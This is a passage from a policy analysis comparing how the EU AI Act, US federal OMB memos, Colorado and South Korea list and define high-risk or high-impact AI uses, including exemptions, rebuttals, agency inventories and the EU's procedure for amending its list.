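Providers decide whether the filter applies to their own systems, and they save money if it does. For example, a provider that claims the exemption doesn't need the Act's quality management system, the largest expense in the 2021 forecast. No authority has to approve the claim before the product goes on sale. Complaints are unlikely to expose many false claims, since a rejected job applicant may not know that the employer used the software.

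But without a filter, the full duties would also apply to trivial tools. The Commission's examples of exempt hiring tools include one that schedules interviews and one that sends applicants an email with their name and pronouns to confirm receipt. A conformity assessment of the email tool would protect nobody. Lawmakers might then write narrower entries, which could exclude harmful systems along with harmless ones.

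This is a strong argument for having a filter, but a weaker one for letting providers apply it themselves. Authorities could approve each exemption in advance. That would be safer for applicants, but officials would spend time reviewing scheduling tools and confirmation emails when they could be investigating ranking software. The profiling rule makes self-assessment less dangerous, because a provider can't lawfully exempt a system that scores people, however harmless it believes the scores to be. Self-assessment seems acceptable if authorities regularly check a sample of the claims. There will be little evidence on whether they do until the duties for Annex III systems start in December 2027.

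Providers decide for themselves whether an entry covers their product, and a provider that decides it doesn't has nothing to register. This makes it easier to cheat by mislabelling a product than by misusing the filter. A company that wanted to hide a CV-ranking tool would do better to call it general document software than to claim an exemption and put its name in a public database. Authorities that check only the registered exemptions would miss it, so they also need to look at what companies are advertising to recruiters and ask why some of those products aren't in the database.

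## Lists that can be rebutted and lists of decisions

A use that fits no entry in Annex III normally triggers no high-risk duties. US federal agencies instead apply a general definition of AI that needs extra care, along with a list of uses they must presume meet it. An unlisted use can still fall under the definition, and an agency can show that a listed one does not. Colorado listed kinds of decision, while South Korea's law lists a mix of decisions and sectors.

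### A definition with a list behind it

The federal rules come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and use of technology. Its 2024 memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, usually called M-24-10, created two overlapping categories.

AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's rights, opportunities or access to critical government services. It was safety-impacting if its output produced an action, or served as a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human safety, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. For each category, an appendix listed 14 uses that were presumed to qualify, and medical AI was on both lists.

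Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow minimum practices for these uses or stop using the AI. They had to assess its impact, test it in realistic conditions, have someone independent evaluate it, and monitor it afterwards. For rights-impacting AI, they also had to look for discrimination and tell people when the AI led to a decision against them. Where practicable, people could opt out or ask a human to reconsider.

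The memo covered only AI used by or for agencies. The rights list included "screening tenants," for example, but the memo did not apply to a private landlord's screening program. The memo also excluded national security systems, and its minimum practices did not bind intelligence agencies.

### Why the lists changed after the draft

OMB published a draft in November 2023 and received 208 written comments. It replied in OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), which came out with the final memo. When people proposed new entries, it considered factors such as:

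- whether a federal agency was likely to do the thing at all;
- whether the use was specific enough for an agency to reduce its risks;
- whether the draft lists already covered it.

Some commenters wanted to list every use of AI in healthcare. This fits the second factor badly, and the final lists instead include specific functions, such as diagnosing patients and allocating care under public insurance. Others proposed adding drug safety mechanisms and predicting where crimes will happen. The final lists include crime forecasting but not drug safety mechanisms. OMB gave its factors for the lists as a whole, so readers can't tell which factor led it to accept or reject each proposal.

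OMB was more specific about face recognition. After commenters raised concerns about unreliable police matches, it said it had added an entry on identifying suspects, known criminals, missing people and victims, or anyone in a public space. The final memo is broader than that explanation. One entry covers all biometric identification in law enforcement, whoever the person is, and another covers picking people out of a crowd in public places.

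OMB also rejected three larger changes. Some commenters wanted an exhaustive list focused on consequential decisions, but OMB answered that no list could be complete because AI was changing too quickly and agencies' work varied too much. It decided against risk tiers like the EU's because it thought they would be less streamlined. It also declined to ban uses such as predictive policing and emotion recognition, and relied instead on a rule that agencies must not use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks.

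Its best argument for a flexible list appears in a reply about security approvals. A program that summarises text needs very different testing for news articles than for reviewing applications for veterans' benefits. Whether a list included or omitted "summarising documents", it would treat both uses the same way. A definition based on the effect of the output can distinguish them, though someone has to apply it honestly.

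### From 28 entries to 15

In April 2025, OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, which merged the two categories into high-impact AI. The definition still requires the AI's output to serve as a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect. That effect may be on rights or privacy, access to things such as housing and credit, critical government services, health and safety, critical infrastructure, public safety, or strategic assets. The definition no longer includes the environment.

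The new memo has 15 presumed uses. The table compares them with the 28 earlier entries.

| Subject | Lists of 2024 | List of 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, emergency services, food safety, traffic control | Named in detail, with a separate entry for summoning first responders | General wording on safety-critical functions | Merged |
| Elections and voting systems | Named | Not named | Dropped |
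| Robots and vehicles | Two entries | One entry, only if they could seriously injure people | Merged and narrowed |
| Use of force | Kinetic force, chemical or biological agents, electromagnetic impulses | Attack or active defence that could seriously injure people | Reworded |
| Hazardous chemicals and biological agents | Named | Named | Kept |
| Design and testing of dangerous equipment | Named | Named | Kept |
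| Industrial emissions and waste | Two entries | Not named | Dropped |
| Healthcare | The same long entry on both lists | One shorter entry | Merged |
| Security of government buildings | Named | Named | Kept |
| Sanctions and trade controls | Named | Named | Kept |
| Limiting protected speech | Named | Named | Kept |
| Detecting weapons or violence | In any setting | In law enforcement | Narrowed |
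| Other law enforcement | Included predicting victims, detecting gunshots and monitoring prisons | Those three not named; crime forecasts, suspect identification and biometrics remain | Narrowed |
| Immigration | Risk assessments, location tracking, migration forecasts | Risk assessments | Narrowed |
| Picking people out in public by biometrics | Named | Named | Kept |
| Detecting emotions or deception | Named | Not named | Dropped |
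| Copying a person's voice or likeness without consent | Named | Not named | Dropped |
| Education | Admissions, cheating, student aid and more | Not named | Dropped |
| Child protection, custody and adoption | Named | Not named | Dropped |
| Housing | Tenant screening, home valuation, mortgages | Access to public housing | Narrowed |
| Credit and tax | Loans, credit scores, interest rates, audits | Federal loans | Narrowed |
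| Employment | Any employment, including workplace surveillance | Federal employment, now including moves to new tasks or teams | Mostly narrowed |
| Government benefits | Eligibility, access, fraud and penalties | Much the same | Kept |
| Official translation | Live interpreting only if no competent interpreter was present | Any translation that directly informs a decision | Widened |

Some of these cuts probably make little difference. Agencies mostly hire federal staff, so limiting the employment entry to federal jobs excludes few of their systems. States and counties handle most child protection cases, so the entry for those cases would do badly on OMB's first factor from 2024. But a federal border officer might well want to detect deception, so the same reasoning doesn't work for that use.

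A use removed from the list can still be high-impact. If an agency lets AI decide who gets student aid, the definition covers the system because it mentions access to education. But if the agency decides the system is not high-impact, it no longer has to explain why in writing. The list mainly determines who has to give reasons, so removing an entry makes a use easier to overlook, even though the duties still apply in principle.

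### What "a principal basis" means

The principal-basis test was already in both definitions in M-24-10, though commentators often describe it as new in 2025. The important change was in the sentence that introduces the list. In 2024, the presumption applied if AI was used to "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. In 2025, it applies only if the AI "serves as a principal basis" for the agency's decision or action.

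Suppose an immigration officer sees a risk score, interviews the applicant and then decides. The score probably influences the officer significantly, so in 2024 the presumption would have applied, and the agency would have needed a documented assessment to rebut it. Under the 2025 wording, the agency can argue that the presumption never arose because the officer based the decision on the interview. Whether the presumption applies now depends partly on the role the score played in the decision, which is the question the presumption was supposed to settle. Another passage of M-25-21 still requires written notice for any use "in these categories" that an official finds not to be high-impact, so it is safer for the agency to document that finding anyway.

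Neither memo explains how much a decision must depend on an output for the output to be "a principal basis". The word "a" allows a decision to have more than one principal basis, so the risk score and the interview could both qualify. M-25-21 also states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight, which resembles the European Commission's position on human reviewers.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, says in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* that it can be very hard to tell whether an AI output is a principal basis for a decision. She suggests asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Her test would be easier to apply, but it would also cover a search tool that finds an applicant's file. The 2024 wording, "significantly influence", was a reasonable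 compromise because it would have kept a risk score on the list and left the search tool off.

### Rebuttals, waivers and pilots

Rebutting the presumption means finding that a listed use does not meet the definition. Under M-24-10, only the agency's chief AI officer could do this, and only with a documented risk assessment of the particular system and its context. The officer had to report the finding to OMB within 30 days and confirm each year that it still held.

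M-25-21 relaxed this procedure. An "appropriate agency official" can now make the finding and notify the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer may overturn the finding at any time, but has to give it to OMB only if OMB requests it. The agency must still publish a summary of each finding with its justification, unless law or government policy prevents it.

A waiver, by contrast, leaves the use classified as high-impact but lets the agency skip one or more of the minimum practices. In both memos, the chief AI officer must find, from a written assessment of the system, that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. For example, an agency might seek a waiver if a required test meant switching off a flood-warning system during a storm.

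The chief AI officer can't delegate this decision, and must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year. In its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), OMB told agencies to publish summaries of their waivers by 3 April 2026. If a use is too sensitive to name, the agency must still include it in a published count of uses with waivers. Rebuttals are now easier to obtain than waivers and remove more duties, so an agency that wants to avoid the practices has good reason to try a rebuttal first.

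M-25-21 also exempts pilots from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still let people choose whether to take part where possible, and apply the practices where practicable. The memo sets no maximum number of people or months, so a large agency could affect many people with a program it calls a pilot.

### What agencies reported for 2025

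Most US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year, but the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that OMB released the combined 2025 inventory on 14 April 2026 and that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the listed uses.

The total was 3,611. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calculates a 105% increase from 1,757 in 2024, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase at 69%. They start from different 2024 totals, since the percentages in the Brookings analysis imply about 2,130.

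Neither percentage measures how much more AI the government uses. NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425. The agency told FedScoop that it had changed its reporting rather than its use of AI, mainly by including research projects. OMB also let agencies report collectively on 20 common uses, such as drafting documents, generating code and unlocking phones by face. Agencies must still report any of these uses separately if it is high-impact.

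Agencies marked 445 uses, or 12.3% of the total, as high-impact, according to Brookings. In 2024 they had marked 351, or 16.5%, as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. The lower share is weak evidence that the new definition is narrower, because NASA alone added about 400 uses, nearly all of them not high-impact.

Brookings made a better comparison by matching more than 1,000 uses by agency and name from 2024 to 2025. Of those that agencies had marked as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 remained high-impact in 2025 and 32 did not. Eight others became high-impact for the first time. Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision. The new rules therefore seem to have shortened the list of covered uses only modestly, at least among those that kept the same name.

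FedScoop counted 110 uses that agencies had presumed were high-impact but then determined were not, about one for every four they marked high-impact. Several agencies edited their inventories around the April 2026 deadline for the minimum practices, and some removed high-impact labels. Removing a label late may be an honest correction, but it also means the agency no longer has to follow the practices or stop using the system.

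Brookings found that the inventory entries for more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required details about managing risk. An agency may have done the testing without recording it, but outsiders can't tell, which defeats much of the purpose of publishing an inventory.

### The FBI's threat triage

One of the 32 downgraded uses was machine learning that triages threats at FBI field offices. It is a hard case because triage determines what people look at first but not what they do about it. Suppose 1,000 tips arrive in a week and the software puts 50 at the top. Agents read those 50 and choose which to investigate, so the FBI could argue that the agents' judgement, not the ranking, is the principal basis for each investigation.

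That argument is much weaker for the other 950 tips. If nobody reads a warning about a planned shooting until the following week, the ranking was the main reason for the delay. According to M-25-21, AI can create risk when it "silently declines to take an action". The memo's definition also covers actions with a significant effect on public safety, and choosing which warnings are read later is arguably one.

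The downgrade would be easier to defend if agents read every tip the same day and the ranking affected only the order in which they read them. The public needs details like these to judge the decision. In FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement, FBI Doubles AI Applications*, Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains that the Justice Department's descriptions are ambiguous and make it hard to tell who is checking the systems.

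### The national-security bans

OMB's memos leave out national security systems, which had their own rules from October 2024. Executive Office of the President's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) included what OMB had refused to write seven months earlier, a list of banned uses. Agencies could not use AI to:

- profile or track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights;
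- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer;
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion;
- infer emotions from data about a person, without a lawful and justified reason;
- infer traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone;
- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and trained oversight;
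- make the final decision on someone's immigration status;
- circulate intelligence reports based solely on AI without a clear warning;
- remove human involvement from critical steps in a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

Several of these bans had little effect of their own because they prohibited what was already unlawful. Others added new limits, including those on immigration decisions and nuclear weapons. The framework also listed uses presumed to be high-impact, including those in M-24-10's appendix when the activity took place in the United States, affected US persons or concerned immigration.

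The framework is almost certainly no longer in force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, rescinds National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". It does not name the framework, but the framework was written to carry out National Security Memorandum 25, so it is hard to see what else the phrase would mean. The campaign group EPIC also connects the two in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*.

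The new memorandum forbids agencies from developing or using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and requires them to respect the Constitution and privacy law. It gives officials 90 days, until early September 2026, to issue a new policy that follows rules such as M-25-21 as far as appropriate. Copying M-25-21 would not restore the earlier bans, because that memo contains none. The reference to M-25-21 shows that it was still the model for civilian agencies in mid-2026.

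### Colorado's consequential decisions

The exhaustive list of decisions that OMB rejected in March 2024 became law in Colorado two months later. Senate Bill 24-205 covered decisions with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a person could get any of the following, or on its cost or terms:

- education or employment;
- financial or lending services;
- essential government services;
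- healthcare, housing or insurance;
- legal services.

An AI system was high-risk if it made such a decision or was a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that its output assisted in the decision and could alter the result. This test is easier to meet than the federal one, and it would have covered the immigration officer's risk score if Colorado had regulated immigration. Much like the EU's filter, the law also exempted narrow procedural tasks and some tools that detect patterns in past decisions.

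Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact, and tell people when it was used. Someone who received an adverse decision could get an explanation, correct wrong data and appeal. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law.

None of these duties took effect. The law was due to apply from 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, Colorado replaced it with Senate Bill 26-189, which is due to apply from 1 January 2027. The new law still lists consequential decisions and covers technology that materially influences them. It drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments but keeps the requirements for notices, explanations, corrections and human review.

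A list of decisions covers hiring in any industry, so it avoids the problem that made the European Commission's first sector test fail. It also covers private tenant screening, which Annex III leaves out. However, it misses harm that involves no decision about a particular person, such as a sexual deepfake or a power cut caused by faulty grid software.

### South Korea's high-impact areas

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, deals with the power cut by listing sectors alongside decisions. Its high-impact areas are:

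- energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport;
- healthcare services and medical devices;
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations or arrests;
- assessments that greatly affect a person's rights, such as hiring and loan screening;
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service;
- the evaluation of pupils from early childhood to secondary school.

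South Korea's government can add areas to the list by presidential decree. The list covers a system only if it is used in one of these areas and can significantly affect life, physical safety or basic rights. This is close to the two-part test in the Commission's 2020 White Paper, but South Korea avoided that test's gap for hiring by listing hiring as a decision. The Act also has separate duties for models trained with very large amounts of computation.

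Companies must check in advance whether their AI is high-impact, and they can ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. A ministry ruling gives a small company more certainty than the EU's self-assessment, though officials will need the time and expertise to examine each request.

Operators of high-impact AI must manage its risks, explain its results as far as technically possible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. The Act's maximum administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A large company may care more about a public order to fix its product than about the fine.

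### One benefits tool, three regimes

Suppose a company sells a program that helps officials decide applications for income support. The program is trained on past cases and recommends approval, refusal or further checks for each application. A caseworker makes the decision and can ignore the advice, but follows it in 19 cases out of 20.

If a US federal agency uses the program, it falls within the entry on benefits, and the dispute is about whether the recommendation is a principal basis for the decision. The 95% agreement doesn't settle this, because caseworkers may read each file carefully and usually reach the same conclusion, or they may simply click "accept". The agency could test this by giving caseworkers a sample of applications without the recommendations and comparing the decisions. If many refusals turned into approvals, it would be hard to deny that the recommendation was a principal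 basis.

In Colorado, the same program would have been high-risk under the 2024 law even if caseworkers read every file, because its advice assists them and can change the result. The replacement law should cover it too, since a recommendation to refuse is a fairly clear way of materially influencing a decision. The 2024 law applied to those "doing business" in Colorado, which plainly included the company but less plainly the benefits office, a public agency.

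South Korea's Act lists eligibility decisions by public bodies, so the company would only have to consider whether the program could significantly affect basic rights. It probably could, because a wrongful refusal may leave someone without money for food or rent. The caseworker's role does not appear in the definition. The benefits office might avoid the operator's duties by arguing that it only uses the program and does not offer an AI service.

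| Rules | Is the program covered? | What the applicant can expect |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-10 (2024–2025) | Presumed so if it significantly influences decisions | Notice of an adverse decision, human review, and an opt-out where practicable |
| M-25-21 | Only if its output is a principal basis | Human review and an appeal, when appropriate |
| Colorado's 2024 law (never applied) | Yes, as a substantial factor | Notice, explanation, correction of data and an appeal |
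| Colorado from 2027 | Very probably | Notice, explanation, correction of data and human review |
| South Korea | Probably, as an eligibility decision | Notice that the service uses AI, and an explanation where technically possible |

The applicant is worst off under M-25-21. If an official decides that the program isn't a principal basis for the decision, none of the minimum practices apply. Even if they apply, the memo no longer requires the agency to tell a rejected applicant that AI was involved, and an applicant who doesn't know is less likely to question the recommendation. Other federal law may still give the applicant a right to appeal the refusal itself.

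The federal memo, M-25-21, is stricter about fraud. It lists detecting fraud against government services as a presumed use, so the presumption would cover a feature the company added to flag suspicious applications. Colorado's 2024 law exempted most anti-fraud technology unless it was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, so a flag that only prompted a phone call might have been exempt. In South Korea, the company would have to ask whether looking for fraud is part of checking eligibility.

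A simpler version of the program might fall outside the federal rules. If it only compares an applicant's income with a limit officials typed in, it isn't AI under M-25-21, which excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. But a mistyped limit could still stop thousands of payments overnight.

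## Amending a list through formal review

After little more than a year, OMB replaced its lists of presumed uses by issuing a new memo. In the EU, the procedure depends on which part of a list someone wants to change.

| Change | Who decides | Procedure | Commission must review the need for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or modify a use case in one of the eight areas | Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block | Every year |
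| Remove a use case | Commission | The same, on stricter conditions | Every year |
| Change the conditions of the filter | Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block | In the general review of the Act, by August 2029 |
| Add or extend an area | Parliament and Council | New legislation | By 2 August 2028, then every four years |
| Add, change or remove a ban | Parliament and Council | New legislation | Every year |

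*Article 112*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's review clause, gives the review dates. The Commission must look for gaps every year and report to Parliament and the Council, but it has to propose new legislation only "if necessary".

### Entries are easier to add than to remove

To add a use case, the Commission must find it at least as risky as those already listed. To remove one, it must find that the use "no longer poses any significant risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that the deletion would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

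Some uses could therefore be too risky to remove from the list even though they wouldn't be risky enough to add. Suppose that software for detecting cheating in exams, which is already in Annex III, turned out to be less risky than anything else there but still led schools to accuse a few innocent students each year. The Commission couldn't remove it, because a falsely accused student can lose a place at university. But if the software weren't already listed, its risk would be too low for the Commission to add it.

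The condition about overall protection is a further obstacle to deleting an entry. Deletion ends the duties attached to the entry, so people would normally lose some protection unless another EU law gave them much the same. The other condition is that the use no longer poses any significant risk. In its first annual review, the European Commission paraphrased this as no longer posing "a high risk of harm", which is easier to show, but a court would apply the wording of the Act.

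Modifying an entry may be an easier way to narrow the list than removing one. For example, the Commission could reword the entry on learning outcomes so that it no longer covers practice tests. The conditions for modifying an entry are the same as for adding one, so, read literally, they concern only the systems that the new wording would cover. A student who objected could argue that the change was in effect a removal.

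The legal researcher Cabral considers a similar shortcut in his 2025 article *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems under the AI Act*. The Commission could widen the filter until it exempted nearly every system under an entry. He thinks this would probably breach the Act, which requires changes to the filter to be consistent with changes to Annex III.

### How Parliament or the Council can block a change

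After the Commission adopts a delegated act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. An objection from either one stops the act. If both tell the Commission before the period ends that they won't object, the act can enter into force sooner.

Neither Parliament nor the Council can amend the Commission's text, so a government that liked four new entries and disliked a fifth would have to accept or reject all five. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, not just of those voting, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against objecting. The Council needs a qualified majority to object, which is at least 72% of member states with at least 65% of the EU's population.

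Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power, though acts already in force would remain valid. Otherwise the power lasts for five years from 1 August 2024 and renews for another five unless either institution opposes this at least three months before the end. The annual reviews are required only while the Commission holds this power. If Parliament blocked renewal in 2029, the Commission would no longer have to review the bans every year, even though it has never had the power to change them.

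It is less clear when the Commission can start using this power. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, another online copy of the law, gives 2 December 2027 as the date the article starts to apply for Annex III. The date comes from the European Union's 2026 amendment, which postponed the section of the Act that contains Article 7. Read literally, the amendment leaves the Commission only 20 months of the first five-year period to change Annex III.

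The amendment supports this reading because it makes an exception for the Commission's duty to issue guidelines, which is in the same section, but not for Article 7. On the other hand, the five-year period would be odd if the Commission couldn't use the power for the first 40 months. The Commission could avoid the problem by preparing an act now and adopting it in December 2027. That would be soon enough for most purposes, since the duties for Annex III systems don't begin before then.

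### What went into the first review

The European Commission published its first annual review on 20 May 2026. It had missed a deadline of August 2025, as Bertuzzi reported before the review was finished. As evidence, the Commission used the views of member states, a public consultation and a database of AI incidents.

The Commission put its questions to member states in May and June 2025, through working groups of the AI Board, which is made up of national representatives. Most of those present saw no need to change the bans, and nine states confirmed this in writing. Many said the same about Annex III, and seven confirmed it in writing. Their main reason was too little experience with the rules. The bans had applied for only a few months, authorities could not enforce them until August 2026, and the high-risk duties had not started.

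The public consultation ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025 and received 547 responses. Of these, 150 came from companies, 56 from civil society organisations and five from consumer organisations. Just over 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and about 20% proposed additions to the high-risk list.

The European Commission reported that a "substantial number" of respondents to its consultation considered the high-risk list in Annex III adequate, but it counted everyone who had skipped the question as satisfied. A software company that answered only the questions about its own products would have counted as a supporter of the whole list. The consultation is therefore useful for gathering suggestions, but not for measuring how many people are content with the list.

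The Commission took its incident data mainly from a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. The monitor uses AI to collect reports from public sources, mostly news media. It contained 3,791 incidents from 1 January 2024 to 31 May 2025, which the Commission sorted by the part of the law that might deal with them. The Commission gave only approximate shares, so the numbers in the last column are rough estimates based on them.

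| Where the incident belonged | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the Act, or sufficiently covered by other EU law | Almost half | Up to 1,900 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and self-driving cars | About 10% | 380 |
| Transparency duties, or a risk that had caused no harm yet | The remainder, about 10% | 380 |
| Possibly relevant to the bans | About 20% | 760 |
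| Possibly relevant to the areas of Annex III | About 10% | 380 |

The first group included copyright disputes, privacy violations and military AI. The Commission closely examined only the last two groups, which together made up about 30% of the total.

Some incidents in the group on bans involved practices that were already illegal, such as emotion recognition at work. Many others did not clearly fall under any ban, and from these the Commission identified sexual deepfakes and AI used for scams as two problems. It concluded that the existing bans did not cover sexual deepfakes but might cover scams that caused significant financial harm.

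A large share of the Annex III group matched existing entries. These included software that scans CVs and a program that wrongly flagged people on housing benefit for fraud. The Commission judged others less serious than the listed uses. For example, cameras that detect traffic offences usually lead to administrative rather than criminal consequences. A considerable number fell within one of the eight areas but did not clearly match an entry, and many of these involved political disinformation.

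### What the Commission flagged

The Commission left Annex III unchanged, but marked several uses for monitoring.

| Use | Who or what raised it | Commission's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy and companion chatbots | A member state and the consultation | Existing rules cover some of the risk; collect more evidence |
| Tenant screening, and access to telecoms and utilities | Consultation | Collect data on actual harm |
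| Car, home, disability and professional liability insurance | Consultation | Collect data on actual harm |
| Debt collection | Consultation | Watch how widely companies use it and what harm it does |
| Infrastructure systems that are not safety components | Consultation | Watch how widely operators use them and what harm they do |
| Deciding on permits, such as driving and firearms licences | A member state | Scant evidence so far |
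| Political deepfakes | Incidents | Other rules cover part of the risk; guidelines may clarify the rest |
| Addictive design | Consultation | Existing bans cover the worst cases |
| Malware | A member state | Other EU law seems sufficient |

The Commission, like the member states, waited mainly because the high-risk rules did not yet apply and companies had no final guidelines on what the entries meant. This is a good reason to delay judging whether the duties work, but a weaker reason to delay judging whether the list has gaps. The lack of an entry for private landlords, for example, can be seen by reading Annex III.

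Tenant screening is the clearest case in which the Commission could act alone, because private renting probably falls within the area of essential services. The Commission wants empirical data on actual harm before it considers adding an entry. Article 7 requires less, since significant concerns about likely harm also count. The Commission itself had less evidence than this for emergency dispatch and infrastructure in 2021.

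In May, the Commission found little evidence that AI for deciding on permits needed high-risk status. The recitals of the European Union's July amendment give almost the same systems as an example of harmful bias, stating that biased tools for assessing applications for public permits or licences can "effectively prevent certain groups from accessing public services". Both statements can be true, because the recitals describe what such tools can do, not how often they do it. Lawmakers responded by allowing providers and deployers to process sensitive data to look for bias, but did not require them to look for it.

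In mid-2025, respondents asked for an infrastructure entry that covered more than safety components. About a year later, the amendment instead narrowed the definition of "safety component".

### The chatbots that fit no area

Therapy chatbots are harder to deal with than tenant screening. A chatbot that a company markets as a treatment for depression is likely to be a medical device, subject to strict rules, but those rules probably don't apply if the company calls the same chatbot a wellbeing companion. A chatbot that manipulates users into harming themselves may break an existing ban, and one that reads emotions from a user's voice is high-risk. If a chatbot only exchanges text with a lonely person, the Act usually requires the company to do little more than disclose that it is a machine.

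The Commission accepts that most such chatbots don't match any current use case. It could add a use case for them only if they belonged to one of the eight areas, none of which is about health or companionship. The closest area is essential services, but it would be hard to persuade a court that a companion chatbot is an essential service. Monitoring may therefore produce evidence that the Commission can't act on by itself. Adding a new area would require legislation, and the Commission doesn't have to consider new areas until August 2028.

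*The Commission reviewed its AI list* (Smith, 2026) criticises the review on this point. It describes therapy chatbots as the problem that the Commission couldn't classify, and says they have caused documented deaths in Europe. Deaths linked to a product are a strong reason to regulate it, but not necessarily under Annex III. The high-risk duties would require risk management and testing, which could help catch a chatbot that responds badly to talk of suicide. They would also require human oversight, which is harder to imagine for millions of private conversations, and users might not welcome it.

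### Harms that reach the news

Some kinds of harm are more likely than others to appear in the incident database. A fake video of a politician is public, easy to understand and likely to be reported. A rental applicant rejected by a program may not know that a program was involved, and so would have nothing to tell a journalist. This may partly explain why incidents relevant to the bans outnumbered those relevant to Annex III by two to one, since most high-risk uses are decisions that people receive without an explanation.

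The European Commission acknowledges that the database is incomplete, that nobody has verified all of it, and that many incidents happened outside Europe. It also says it avoided exact proportions because the short summaries often made incidents hard to classify. Yet it counted the absence of incidents as evidence of low risk, and gave that as one reason for not listing AI that helps people study on their own. If such a program taught a student badly for a year, the news would be unlikely to report it.

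Better evidence on harms that nobody reports would have to come from people who look for them. Equality bodies could send companies that rent out homes matched applications, identical except for the applicant's name, and compare the replies. Debt advisers could ask clients whether a company had used software to decide when to call or sue them. The Commission plans to coordinate monitoring with national authorities, and it has asked them to watch for uses that fall within a listed area but have no entry of their own. It has not said how they should find unreported harms.

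The Act requires an objective method for rating risk, and the Commission presents the review's procedure as that method. The Commission describes whom it consulted and which legal tests it applied, but it gives no scale or threshold, so another analyst with the same 3,791 incidents could reach different conclusions.

The method did find one serious gap, sexual deepfakes, from incidents that ended in May 2025, seven months before the Grok images. If the Commission had published the review on time in August 2025, lawmakers would have had a public warning about four months before the scandal. They might have ignored it, as the Commission's own package of amendments, proposed in November 2025 after the consultation had closed, included no ban on such deepfakes. Still, a review that appears almost a year after its newest incident is of limited use for finding new dangers.

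### Can the procedure keep up?

Cabral argues that the quick procedure fails when it matters most, because the Commission can't use it to respond to an AI danger outside the eight areas, however serious. The remaining options are to amend the AI Act directly, change it through another law on a related subject, or bring the system under product safety law, all of which he considers slow or awkward. Even a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act took more than a year and a half from proposal to approval, and reopening the AI Act could restart arguments about everything else in it.

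Legislation isn't always slower than a delegated act, as the ban on sexual deepfakes shows. Spain proposed the ban in January 2026, it entered into force on 27 July, and it has applied since 2 December. The Council of the EU (2026) reported that negotiators held their first political meeting on 26 March and had agreed on most of the package by 17 April. A delegated act can take up to six months after adoption if Parliament or the Council extends the objection period. Before adoption, the Commission also has to draft it and consult national experts.

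However, the conditions for an amendment were unusually good. A bill to amend the AI Act was already under negotiation, negotiators were under pressure to meet an August deadline, and the harm had been front-page news for weeks. Debt collection software is unlikely to get the same treatment. Cabral's criticism therefore applies best to serious harms that attract little press coverage.

He instead proposes a test in which each provider assesses the risk its system poses to fundamental rights, and the result decides whether the system is high-risk. Systems currently covered by Annex III would still be presumed high-risk, and a provider could rebut that presumption only by meeting the conditions of the filter. The maker of a companion chatbot would then have to consider the danger to isolated or suicidal users before releasing it, even if no one had added a relevant area to Annex III.

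Cabral thinks companies would benefit as well. A company that spends years developing a product could run the test at the start, but it can't predict what lawmakers will add to a list. His example is general-purpose AI models, for which lawmakers created a new category during the negotiations. A provider whose product is just above the risk threshold could also add safeguards to bring it below. Under a closed list, a provider gains no legal benefit from making an unlisted product safer.

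The obvious objection is that providers would be judging their own products. Cabral answers that the presumption would keep protection at its present level and that enforcement would deter abuse. The presumption resolves the objection for hiring tools and credit scores, which are on the list, but the test is meant for products that aren't, and the presumption doesn't cover those. The maker of a companion chatbot, for example, would decide whether it was high-risk, and that assessment would stand until an authority challenged it.

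The claim about certainty is also doubtful. Even with a list, appliedAI could not classify 40% of the systems it examined in 2023. A general test would probably leave more cases unclear, because a company would have to predict both what an entry meant and how an authority would weigh a harm. Still, a test limited to products outside the eight areas would cover the chatbots without changing the rest of the list, and might be worth trying.

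### The case for waiting

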